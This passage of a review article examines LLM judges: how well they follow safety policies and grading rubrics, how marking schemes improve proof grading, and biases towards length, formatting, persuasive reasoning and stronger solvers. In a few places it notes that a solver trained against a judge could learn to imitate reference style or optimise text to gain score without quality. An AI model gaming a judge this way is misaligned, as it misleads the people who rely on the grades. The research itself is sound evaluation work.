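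### Safety rules that differ from the usual ones

It's hard to tell whether a judge follows a rubric if it would have given the same grades without one. Gonzalez and colleagues' comparison of two rubrics for grading proofs had a related weakness, because no expert had graded under the stricter one. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by changing the rules and working out which verdicts should change.

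One study tested 13 judges on whether requests that a user might send to a chatbot were safe under a written policy. People had labelled the subject and severity of every request, so the correct verdict under any new policy could be worked out from those labels. On average, the judges were about as accurate without the usual policy as with it, which suggests that they already applied something similar.

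The researchers then wrote two unusual policies. One counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. The other counted every mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even a request for information about where to find help. On a multilingual set, over 15% of verdicts should have changed, but the judges changed only about 5%.

When the researchers removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the same requests into "class 1" and "class 2" by the same rules, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. So misunderstanding the rules can't have caused most of the judges' failure to follow them. The words "safe" and "unsafe" apparently led the judges to apply the standards they had learned in training.

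As a control, another policy defined only ball sports as unsafe. Most judges applied this rule perfectly, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, misjudged 15% to 45% of the requests that were dangerous in the ordinary sense and had nothing to do with sport. These errors are failures to follow the grading rule, though a developer might welcome them in a safety filter.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found judges much more responsive. They asked judges to assess records of AI agents' actions under a strict policy and then under a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe", the expected direction under a more lenient policy. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 59% changed, all in that direction.

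The two results are compatible. Weng and colleagues changed how much risk counted as a violation but kept the categories the same, whereas Alloula and colleagues reversed familiar ideas of what is dangerous. A judge may follow an instruction to be less strict much more readily than one to treat self-harm as safe. Similarly, a judge of explanations might follow an instruction to overlook small gaps but not one to accept a method it would otherwise mark wrong, though neither study tested this.

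Judges also reacted to wording that should have made no difference. When Weng and colleagues moved a policy's exceptions to a separate section at the front, without changing their meaning, up to 9.1% of verdicts changed, in addition to those that would change if the same prompt were rerun. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no extra changes, but 6.3% of its verdicts differed between identical runs, so its inconsistency looks more like noise than sensitivity to wording.

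The numbering of a scale can also affect a judge's scores. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers on a scale but kept the criteria, and found widespread inconsistencies across seven judges. Averaging the scores from the original and reversed scales reduced the effect.

### Checking one criterion at a time

Judges make mistakes even when the rubric doesn't conflict with their knowledge. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,486 cases in which a judge must decide whether a response meets a single criterion. The criteria concern instructions such as including certain content, keeping to a format or playing a role, so they are simpler than most criteria for a proof or a diagnosis.

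To find cases on which models disagreed, the researchers had four models check each response against its whole list of criteria, then discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The same models then considered the remaining criteria one at a time. If they now agreed, the case went into the easy set. If they still disagreed, the models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four models' reasons, and the case went into the hard set if these two reached the same verdict.

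The table shows balanced accuracy, on which guessing would score 50%. A dash means the judge appears only in the hard-set results.

| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7% |

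These figures say little about accuracy on an ordinary rubric, because the benchmark leaves out everything on which the four models agreed from the start. The labels are also imperfect. When two people checked 160 of them, they agreed with 85%. If the people were right, even a perfect judge would match only about 85% of the labels, so Gemini 3 Pro may be close to the highest score that means anything. (o3 scored 84.8% on the hard set, but it had helped to produce the labels.)

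Pan and colleagues then compared two ways of using a rubric. GPT-4.1 scored 63.4% when it judged all the criteria in one call and 75.5% when it judged each criterion in a separate call. Writing reasons before the verdict raised these figures to 70.4% and 82.2%. Qwen 2.5 32B improved similarly, from 61% with neither change to 77% with both.

Separate checks have a larger advantage here than they would on a random sample, because the researchers kept criteria that had caused disagreement when models saw the whole list, and took the labels from later stages that examined criteria separately. It is still believable that separate checks are more accurate, since *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also found that checking criteria in batches takes less effort but is less accurate.

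The grading method can change a solver's score considerably. When three judges graded the same responses from Qwen 2.5 7B using the whole list at once, without writing reasons, the scores they gave ranged from 55% (GPT-5.1) to 80% (GPT-4o). When they checked each item separately and wrote reasons, the range narrowed to 62–74%.

Written reasoning helped here, but it made GPT-4o worse at applying some of the false references. A judge checking whether a response includes a required point has to find the relevant passage, and writing out its reasons makes it search for one. Comparing an answer with a false reference is trivial, so further reasoning mostly gives the judge a chance to bring in outside knowledge.

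Checking each criterion separately isn't enough to apply caps and deductions, which depend on several criteria together. In the stone example, the judge can decide line 2 on its own, but it needs that result to apply line 4. Once the judge has ruled on each line, a program could add up the marks and apply the cap. That would also prevent a judge from listing every fault and then giving a score of 5.

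### How far ordinary instruction-following carries over

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts with increasing detail. GPT-4 Turbo's scores had a correlation of 0.414 with human scores when the prompt asked only about quality, and 0.468 when it named a criterion such as coherence. Also defining the criterion and each score raised the correlation only to 0.469.

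Detailed instructions help more when a grader couldn't guess them, and many of the criteria were familiar ones like fluency, on which the model may already have agreed with the human graders. For step-by-step reasoning problems, however, the average correlation across models rose from 0.349 with the criterion's name to 0.392 with the full rubric.

Evidence from exam marking in 2026 is more favourable. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small judges with a rubric gave nearly the same scores as the most expensive ones, and that almost all of the rubric's effect came from the official answer it contained. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. This is consistent with comparing an answer with a stated solution being an easy instruction to follow. However, agreement between judges doesn't prove that they applied every line of the rubric correctly.

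Grading often requires a model to go against its own judgment of what is true or good. Ordinary tests of instruction-following, such as asking for three paragraphs or a certain format, rarely do. The ball-sports policy and the "class 1" and "class 2" labels suggest that judges can follow unfamiliar rules quite well when the rules don't conflict with their training. A good result on ordinary instructions is therefore decent evidence that a judge can apply a clear, uncontroversial criterion, but weak evidence that it will apply one that conflicts with its own judgment.

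Agreement with experts doesn't show whether a judge follows grading instructions either. Alloula and colleagues found no consistent link between how accurate a judge was and how readily it adopted a new policy. A developer who wants to test whether a judge follows a particular rubric needs explanations that would get different grades under the rubric and under the judge's usual standard, like the pupil's answer of 45 metres.

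## What reference solutions and marking schemes add

Following a marking scheme is useful only if the scheme leads to better grading. Krumdick and colleagues recommend giving the judge a correct answer written by a person, and Zhou and colleagues' medical judges did far better when the prompt included experts' reasoning. Neither study compared a full solution with a scheme that gives points for each part of the solution.

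Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. Their collection, ProofBench, has 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem, for a total of 435 proofs.

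Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote a marking scheme for each problem, based on reference solutions. Experts with a background in such competitions considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable. The experts then scored the proofs from 0 to 7, using the schemes as a guide and giving credit for other valid methods. Two experts graded 41% of the proofs, and their scores differed by at most one point on 87.5% of those.

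Six judges scored the same proofs with four levels of material in the prompt. The table shows their mean absolute error in points.

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
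| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every judge more than the reference solution did, but GPT-4o with the scheme was less accurate than o3 with neither.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters most, then the supplied material, then the wording of the instructions. The wording clearly comes last, since it changed the error by at most 0.2 points. The order of the other two depends on whether GPT-4o is included. With a marking scheme, the other five judges had errors between 1.02 and 1.30, so the choice among them changed the error by less than 0.3 points, whereas the scheme reduced each judge's error by 0.6 to 1.5 points.

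For every judge except o3, the marking scheme alone worked better than the scheme and the reference solution together. Differences in the prompts may explain much of this. Judges given only the scheme were told to follow it exactly, while those given both were told that the scheme was advisory and asked to credit other valid methods.

Ma and colleagues also tested a strict prompt with both the reference solution and the marking scheme. It reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's error from 1.34 to 1.23 and o4-mini's from 1.37 to 1.27, close to their results with the scheme alone. o3's error rose from 0.96 to 1.10, also close to its result with the scheme alone. o3 may therefore have benefited from being free to credit other methods, and hardly at all from the added reference solution. Ma and colleagues recommend flexible instructions for strong judges and strict ones for weaker judges. This advice is sensible,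 but it rests on three models and differences of about a tenth of a point.

### A marking scheme at work

Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO concerns a polynomial P of degree n with n distinct nonzero roots. For some k smaller than n, every polynomial of degree k with real coefficients that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a non-real root.

The official solution assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction in four steps:

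1. Keep only k + 1 of the roots, so that n = k + 1.
2. Remove one root at a time. This gives n polynomials, each with a zero coefficient. The first and last coefficients can't be zero, which leaves n − 2 positions, so two of the polynomials must have a zero in the same position.
3. Compare those two polynomials, and show that removing both roots at once leaves a polynomial with two zero coefficients in a row.
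4. Prove that such a polynomial can't have roots that are all real and different.

Suppose a solver completes the first two steps and most of the third, but never mentions that the two removed roots are different, which the third step needs. For the fourth step it offers only an example: x³ + 1 has two zero coefficients in a row and just one real root. The scheme would give this invented attempt 4 points:

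| Item in the scheme | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction to n = k + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two zeros in the same position | 2 | 2 |
| Two zero coefficients in a row | 2 | 2 |
| Proof of the final claim | 2 | 0 (examples earn nothing) |
| Minor gap: doesn't use the fact that the roots differ | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 |

The scheme also caps the score at 5 if the proof of the final claim is flawed, which makes no difference here.

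Without the scheme, a judge could easily give this attempt 5 or 6. The final claim is true, so the judge might not deduct points for the missing proof, and only the scheme specifies that the proof is worth two points. Even with the scheme, the judge has to detect on its own that the solver never used the fact that the roots differ.

### Why the material helps

Without a reference solution or marking scheme, o3 scored poor proofs (those worth 0 to 2 points) about 1.7 points too high. This material also raised its scores for good proofs (those worth 5 to 7) by about 0.8 points. It therefore helped o3 tell good proofs from bad ones, rather than just making it stricter.

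On one Putnam problem, o3 graded a proof as "essentially correct" and gave it 7 points. When also given the reference solution and marking scheme, it identified a key inequality that fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which o3's two scores differed most and found that 16 were presented in a sophisticated way but had fundamental errors.

o3's generosity is even more obvious on proofs by two small models, about 70% of which earned nothing. Their average score was 0.85, so a judge that gave every proof 0 would have had an error of 0.85. o3's error was 1.76 without the material and 0.49 with it.

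Judges are also generous outside mathematics. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that judges without a reference answer tended to credit wrong answers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that the ratings of 12 judges clustered near the top of the scale and varied from run to run.

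Without a reference solution or marking scheme, o3 scored proofs 1.4 points too high on problems it couldn't solve. A judge that can solve more of the problems may therefore need less help. But GPT-5, a later model, was no more accurate than o3 when both graded without these materials, and Ma and colleagues tested no models from late 2026.

### Repeated runs, extra stages and choosing a proof

Ma and colleagues' ProofGrader gives o3 a reference solution, a marking scheme and the flexible instructions, then runs it five times and takes the median score. Taking the median reduced the error from an average of 0.98 to 0.93.

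Splitting the grading into stages helped only the weaker judges. When judges gave a pass/fail verdict and a list of errors before a score, o4-mini's scoring error fell from 1.37 to 1.25 and DeepSeek-R1's from 1.36 to 1.30, but o3's rose from 0.96 to 1.07. Asking judges to criticise and reconsider their own grading made little difference.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether better grading helps a judge choose better proofs. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, experts scored all 464, and different judges each picked one proof per problem. ProofGrader's choices had an average expert score of 4.14, compared with 2.48 for a judge that only marked proofs as pass or fail. Always picking the proof the experts scored highest would have given 4.62, so ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the pass/fail judge and the best possible choices.

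A pass/fail judge can't rank two proofs that it passes, which partly explains its poor result. The marking scheme also mattered, since a judge that scored proofs from 0 to 7 without a reference solution or marking scheme chose clearly worse proofs than judges that had a scheme.

ProofGrader even did better than pairwise comparison, which had beaten separate grading in the *Open Proof Corpus*. Ma and colleagues add that comparing pairs takes much more computation. That is true if the judge compares all 120 pairs, but a knockout tournament needs only 15 comparisons, while ProofGrader needs 80 gradings.

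Reference solutions and marking schemes didn't remove every bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.4 points too high even when it had both, while its scores for o3's proofs were about right on average. Some of the excess may not be self-preference, because o3 and DeepSeek-R1 also scored Gemini's proofs too high, by 0.3 and 1.0 points.

### The judge and the experts shared a scheme

The judges in ProofBench used the same marking schemes as the experts, so some of the agreement between them may come from the shared scheme rather than from good judgment. If a scheme gave two points for a trivial remark, both might award them. The experts could also see an optional AI-generated assessment of each proof, which may have biased their scores towards that assessment.

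To test how much the shared scheme mattered, Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference solution with a different scheme. Its error rose from 0.96 with the original scheme, which the experts had also used, to 1.16 with a new one by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.20 with one by o3 itself. With the reference solution alone, it was 1.33. So between a half and two thirds of the scheme's benefit depended on o3 using the same one as the experts. (Ma and colleagues call the original schemes "human" in this comparison, but Gemini wrote those too.)

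o3 ranked the three proofs of each problem about as well with Gemini's new scheme as with the original. Agreement on order, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.52 with the new scheme and 0.50 with the original. The loss of accuracy was therefore mostly in how o3 divided up the points. That is partly a matter of convention, which a judge can learn only from the people who set it. But anyone using a judge with a newly written scheme should expect an error nearer 1.2 than 0.96.

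In *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025), the judge and the human graders didn't share a marking scheme. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote its own schemes from reference solutions. It graded 385 solutions from MathArena, a site that tests models on recent competitions, and solutions to 90 problems from the shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. To balance the MathArena grades, the researchers kept only about one in seven of the solutions that had scored zero. The table shows the mean absolute error on a scale of 0 to 7.

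| Method | MathArena | Olympiad shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Give every solution the average score | 1.87 | 1.68 |
| Judge with no reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Judge with the most similar reference solution | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| The same, plus a simple scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| The same, plus a scheme that gives more points for ideas that are hard to find | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| The same, plus a scheme that gives points for intermediate results | 1.26 | 1.20 |

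Without a reference, the judge did worse than giving every solution the average score. The reference solution alone helped only a little, and most of the improvement came with the marking scheme. Averaging several runs didn't consistently help most of these methods, so the extra computing doesn't explain the improvement. A marking scheme can help a judge considerably even when the experts never used it.

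These results also help explain why official solutions hardly improved the pass/fail verdicts in the *Open Proof Corpus*. Mahdavi and colleagues found that their judge could separate complete solutions from incomplete ones fairly well without a reference, but it had trouble judging partial progress and almost never gave a solution less than 3 points. A marking scheme is most useful when a grader has to decide how much progress an incomplete solution makes, which a pass/fail verdict doesn't require.

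### A different method from the reference

A reference solution can make a judge unfair to a correct solution that uses another method. To address this, RefGrader collects many correct solutions from an online forum, groups them by method, and grades each proof against the group it most resembles. The judge breaks that reference into its main ideas and divides seven points among them.

Giving the judge several reference solutions should help it grade proofs that use known alternative methods, but Mahdavi and colleagues didn't compare several references with a single one, so their results don't show how much it helps. A proof that uses an entirely new method would still have no close match. Their judge also treats any contradiction with the reference as an error. That is right when the contradiction is real, but a judge could mistake a different definition or choice of variables for a contradiction.

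Even short factual answers have this problem. *Natural Questions* and similar test sets list acceptable answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* examines answers that are not on these lists, many of which people considered correct. The average of the leniency and harshness rates was 32% to 35% for judges that relied on the lists, and 16% for a grader that could also look up facts and accept a correct answer missing from the list. Where the list was complete, though, it was hard to do better than simply matching answers against it.

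*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) distinguishes tasks with one acceptable answer from tasks with many. On 500 pairs of answers to questions, a reference answer raised the judge's balanced accuracy from 0.65 to 0.92, partly because a correct answer repeats the reference. In a task where the reference was only one of many acceptable texts, the reference alone didn't help the judge find errors, and it led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors. Under one of the two scoring methods, that increase could have been due to chance, so the evidence that the reference did harm is weak.

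When the judge grades an explanation, the prompt should therefore tell it that other arguments for the same conclusion can also earn full marks.

### Guidance that misleads the judge

Judges sometimes override a reference that conflicts with their own knowledge, but they can also trust a correct reference too much. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,056 pairs of responses from 12 kinds of task, with reference answers and rubrics written by a model. On ordinary pairs, a reference answer improved all six judges' accuracy by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points.

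The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the weaker response in each pair to imitate features of the reference, with instructions to keep its meaning. On these pairs, all six judges were less accurate with the reference than without it. DeepSeek-R1 lost 4.5 points and the others lost 0.2 to 1.7.

Most of these losses are small, and the rewriting itself reduced accuracy more. Without any reference, DeepSeek-V3 was right on 69% of the original pairs and 60% of the rewritten ones. But the result matters for training, because a solver rewarded by a judge might learn to imitate the typical form of a reference solution, and the reference no longer helps the judge on such imitations.

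Li and colleagues also altered olympiad solutions in which a judge had to locate an error. In 32% of cases where the solution copied the reference's style, DeepSeek-R1 missed an error it had originally found. The rate was 36% when the solution leaned towards the reference's method and 8% when it was unaltered. These figures don't show how much of the effect came from having the reference in the prompt, because they compare altered with unaltered solutions, not judges with and without a reference.

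Rubrics also caused problems. Judges tended to overlook qualities that weren't in the rubric, and to give similar marks for different criteria even when a response was clearly weaker on some of them. When judges checked role-play dialogues with up to 20 faults in a single call, they reported at most about 15. Checking one dimension at a time removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none.

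A judge's verdict may also depend more on the wording of a criterion than on the work being graded. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict a judge's verdicts on medical answers from the text of the criterion alone, and its predictions were better than chance.

Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criterion, because few answers satisfy a demanding one, such as naming a drug with its exact starting dose. Predictability therefore isn't necessarily a fault in the judge. To test the judge further, Bagaria and colleagues had a model write one answer to satisfy a criterion and another to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the expected pair of verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 cases, compared with 25% for guessing each verdict at random. When they reversed the criterion's meaning but kept the same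 answer, the verdict changed in 17% to 32% of cases.

Those results are very poor, but they come from a small 2024 model. Another small model wrote the answers and the reversed criteria, and some may not have been true opposites despite a manual check. The test is still worth copying, because anyone with a rubric can write a few pairs of answers that should get opposite verdicts.

### Who writes the scheme

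Experts are expensive, so researchers increasingly have models write the marking schemes. The experts who reviewed early drafts of the ProofBench schemes liked most of them. Their main complaints were that many schemes gave points for stating a lemma or formula without showing why it mattered, and that the schemes tended to divide the points by the steps of the official solution. For one competition problem, the human scheme gave partial credit according to how strong a bound the student had proved, by any method, while the model's scheme gave it for steps of the official proof.

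*The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) studied rubrics for legal due diligence, the review of documents before a deal. One criterion in an expert rubric required the summary to state the total contract value of $43.2 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was given four tasks and their documents, and produced 336 to 478 possible criteria for each task. Together these covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria.

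A rubric with 400 items would be impractical, so the system had to select from the criteria it generated. The 60 it ranked highest covered only 34.9% of the experts' list, although a different 60 from the same pool would have covered 87.6%, as much as the whole pool. Karkehabadi and colleagues conclude that selecting criteria is a bigger obstacle than generating them.

That conclusion needs qualifying, because a simple formula made this choice, not a language model. The formula ranked each criterion by how closely it resembled others in the pool, which favours near-duplicates. Two selection methods that did use a language model also threw out useful criteria and produced worse rubrics than the unfiltered pool. But a rubric that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a single call covered about 78% of the experts' criteria. The study gives good reason to distrust automatic pruning, but less reason to doubt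 that a strong model can write a decent rubric directly. All these figures depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's own decisions about which criteria matched.

An automatically written rubric can still improve on general instructions. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), a judge using such a rubric passed 6 failed tasks in 62 verdicts, compared with 9 under general instructions. It did not wrongly fail any more of the successful tasks, but a difference of three verdicts is too small to establish much.

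It is reasonable for a model to draft the scheme and an expert to correct it. The expert should look especially for missing criteria. On one of the due-diligence tasks used for development, 20% of the remaining gaps required knowledge from outside the documents.

### What a marking scheme can and cannot contain

An expert can write down the right answer, the steps an argument needs, the marks each step is worth and the penalties for likely mistakes. A marking scheme can also settle conventions, such as the deduction the Thai bar examiners disagreed about.

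A marking scheme can replace some specialist knowledge. In the thyroid case, it could give points for asking whether the patient has missed any tablets. A judge without the medical knowledge to explain why this matters could still check whether the explanation includes the question.

Whoever writes a marking scheme has to foresee what solvers will write. One DeepSeek-R1 proof in ProofBench depended entirely on the claim that a certain expression is never negative, but the expression is negative for some values. ProofGrader treated this as a missing justification and gave partial credit. A scheme can include a rule that a false central claim earns no credit, but the judge still has to work out that the claim is false.

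ProofGrader also gave high scores to some proofs whose main claim was wrong but whose sections and lemmas closely matched the scheme. It scored proofs too low when a solver started badly, began again and found a correct proof, because it took off marks for the abandoned attempt, while the experts graded the final argument. A clearer instruction might fix this second error.

It is much harder to specify how serious an unforeseen error would be. A missing case may be trivial in one proof and fatal in another, and a drug that is safe for most patients may be dangerous for one with failing kidneys. An expert can include such details in a scheme for one known proof or patient, but not in a general scheme. Nobody can write a detailed scheme in advance for a new research result, because nobody knows which steps a proof will need.

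## Biases towards how an explanation reads

Even with a marking scheme, ProofGrader gave high scores to some proofs that looked like the expected solution but rested on a false claim. A bias, as the word is used here, is a change in score caused by something that doesn't bear on the quality being graded. To test for one, change only that feature and grade again:

bias = score with the feature − score without it

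If a judge gives a proof 5 points, then 6 after someone adds headings and bold type, the formatting added a point. The tester should also regrade the unchanged proof, because some judges give different verdicts when the same run is repeated.

When testing for these biases, it is hard to change only one feature of an explanation. A longer proof may cover a case that the shorter one skips, and then it deserves the extra marks. Whether a preference is a bias also depends on the grading criterion. Headings can make a proof easier to follow, so a judge may fairly reward them when grading clarity, but they don't make its steps valid.

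### Filling in missing steps

A judge can supply a missing step itself and credit it to the writer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, give an example from their 900 logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists rules and facts in ordinary English, and the solver has to derive a conclusion in as many ways as it can, naming the rules and facts behind every step. One puzzle contains this rule, in shortened form:

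Rule 5: operational and dispensers → controlled

One solver cited Rule 5 along with the two facts, and its step was valid. Another, QwQ-32B, concluded "controlled" from "operational" and "dispensers" without citing the rule, though the two facts alone don't imply that conclusion. Prover9, a program that checks whether a statement follows from given premises, rejected the step, but the LLM judges accepted it.

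This omission is fairly harmless. Rule 5 was in the puzzle, the conclusion was true, and a mathematician might call the mistake a missing citation. But the solver was told to name its premises, so the step did not meet the standard. Filling in a missing premise is dangerous when the premise is false. In the thyroid case, "the TSH is high, so raise the dose" assumes that the patient has been taking the tablets. A judge that silently supplies this assumption will pass the advice.

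Wu and colleagues measured how often different graders agreed with four graduate students, who were also co-authors. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp agreed with the students on 77% of steps when it judged the steps directly, and on 99% when it only translated them into formal notation for Prover9 to check. Gemini 3 Pro, judging directly, agreed on 86%. Wu and colleagues don't report how often judges fill gaps.

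Gap-filling can't explain all of that difference, because DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp also made the opposite mistake of rejecting a valid step. That step combined three premises (one of two conditions holds, and either of them rules out an infection, so there is no infection). A cleaner test of gap-filling would delete Rule 5 from both the puzzle and the solution, because a judge that still passed the step could only have got the rule from its own assumptions.

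### When the reasoning persuades

A judge that sees the reasoning behind an answer has more evidence, but also more text that could mislead it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) measured both effects. Four solvers answered up to 500 questions from each of several test sets. Judges then saw the answers once alone and once with the solver's reasoning, and each time had to reply "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise.

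The table shows leniency rates on short factual questions, calculated from the paper's figures. The column headings name the solver.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B, answer only | Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1, answer only | DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

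Qwen3-8B, a weak judge, passed far more wrong answers when it saw any reasoning with them. This happened on trivia and also on competition mathematics, where its leniency rate rose from 53% to 84% on 140 answers, half of them wrong. Tu and colleagues suggest that a chain of reasoning can stay coherent after an early mistake. For example, when the solver was asked about the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video, it placed the song on the wrong album and then gave a believable account of the wrong woman.

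Part of the stronger judges' apparent improvement with the small solver's reasoning came from stricter grading. Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement with the correct verdicts rose from 76% to 84%, but its harshness rate also rose, from 9% to 44%. It had become stricter with both right and wrong answers, which raised its agreement because 77% of the answers were wrong. Its balanced accuracy fell from 81% to 74%.

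DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled every judge shown. Tu and colleagues think this is because the reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. A simpler reason may be that it contains fewer expressions of doubt. The small solver's reasoning includes remarks such as "Hmm. Maybe the answer is 1958", which a strong judge could take as a warning. The judges also had to answer without reasoning first, so a late-2026 model that thinks before its verdict might be harder to mislead.

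In another experiment, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, including one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The answers stayed the same, and about 45% of them were right. When the sentences came at the start, GPT-4o passed 18% of the answers instead of 49%, and Qwen3-8B passed 61% instead of 91%. Llama 3.1 8B's pass rate hardly changed.

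Making the inserted sentences false didn't have a consistent further effect. GPT-4o passed 13% of the answers with one false sentence and 23% with four. The overall drop is a bias by the definition above, because the judges were grading the answer, which the sentences didn't affect. Tu and colleagues take the drop as a sign that judges can detect problems in reasoning, which would be a strength if the judges were grading the reasoning.

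The direct remedy is to hide the reasoning when only the answer matters. A judge of explanations has to read it.

### Wrong answers from stronger models

In an early study, *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), judges tended to favour solutions from better solvers even when those solutions were wrong. The judges saw two solutions to a mathematics problem and decided whether both, one or neither was correct. The solutions came from eight models, paired in every combination.

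When exactly one solution was correct, the judges' accuracy depended heavily on which model had written it. Llama 3.1 70B sometimes came close to 100% when the generally stronger model was right, but accuracy was often below 20% when the weaker model was right. Stephan and colleagues suspected that stronger models write more convincingly. Simple classifiers they trained on word choice, or on sequences of word types such as a noun followed by a verb, predicted the judges' verdicts correctly about 70% to 75% of the time.

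That figure is less bad than it sounds. Guessing randomly among four verdicts would be right 25% of the time, but always guessing the most common verdict could be right much more often. Word choice may also indicate whether a solution is right.

The preference for stronger solvers may have another cause. When a weak model solves a problem that a strong one gets wrong, the problem probably contains a trap, and the judge may fall into it as well. Later work has found that stronger models' errors are harder to detect, which would produce the same pattern even if the judge had no bias towards style.

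In Tu and colleagues' data, judges who saw only the answers passed fewer of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers than of Qwen3-8B's. When the reasoning was included, they passed more of DeepSeek's. So the reasoning, rather than the answers themselves, made the judges more lenient towards DeepSeek. It is still unclear whether the style of the reasoning or its content had this effect.

A judge's preference for stronger solvers does little harm when the aim is to rank them, because it pushes the ranking in the right direction. This is why the large judges in the 2024 study consistently picked the better model of a pair. The preference does the most harm when a weak solver is right.

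### Length

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer medical questions and then rank and score all the answers. Answers twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher out of eight on average and scored 0.59 points higher on a scale of 0 to 5. For simulated consultations with patients, the difference was 1.7 to 3.0 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges were given.

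These comparisons adjust for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's place in the list. But nobody changed the length alone, and completeness was one of the five grading criteria, so some of the longer answers presumably deserved their scores. An earlier experiment that Ansari and colleagues cite is stronger evidence of a bias towards length, because long responses still scored highly when paired with unrelated questions, which they couldn't have answered completely.

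Judges don't reward length under every rubric. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues used a rubric that required concise writing, and models' explanations failed it mainly because they were too wordy.

The usual remedy is to control for length, either by comparing answers of similar length or by subtracting the average effect of length from the scores. Subtraction can penalise useful content. If one answer has 200 words and another has 400 because it also covers a dangerous drug interaction, taking 0.59 points off the longer one penalises it for including that information. Giving every solver the same word limit avoids this, provided the limit leaves room for a complete answer. To check a particular judge, one can pad an explanation with repetition and see whether the score rises.

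### Formatting and confident tone

The praise for the illegal investment pitch and o3's high marks for sophisticated but wrong proofs both suggest that judges reward polish. Neither result shows how much the polish raised the judges' assessments, because nobody graded the same content without it.

Li and colleagues came closer to a proper test by rewriting responses to imitate a reference answer. But the rewriting changed several features of style at once, so their results don't give separate figures for layout and tone.

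A script can easily strip headings, bold type and bullet points from an explanation before the judge grades it, and grading a sample with and without this formatting would measure the bias. Some layout has to stay, though, because a proof by cases may be unreadable without its line breaks, and a table of test results loses its meaning if the columns run together.

Tone is harder to remove without changing the content. "The dose is too low" and "the dose is probably too low" are different claims. A judge that prefers the first when the evidence is weak is biased, but one that prefers it when the evidence is strong may be right. Deleting "clearly" from a proof is safer, since the word adds no argument.

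More generally, text that somebody has optimised against a judge can gain score without gaining quality.

### Order of presentation

When a judge compares explanations, their order in the prompt can affect the result, as it did for two of Norman and colleagues' most consistent judges. The remedy is to run each comparison in both orders. Suppose two explanations are equally good and the judge picks whichever comes first 70% of the time. With a fixed order, one solver wins 70% of the comparisons. Averaged over both orders, each solver wins half:

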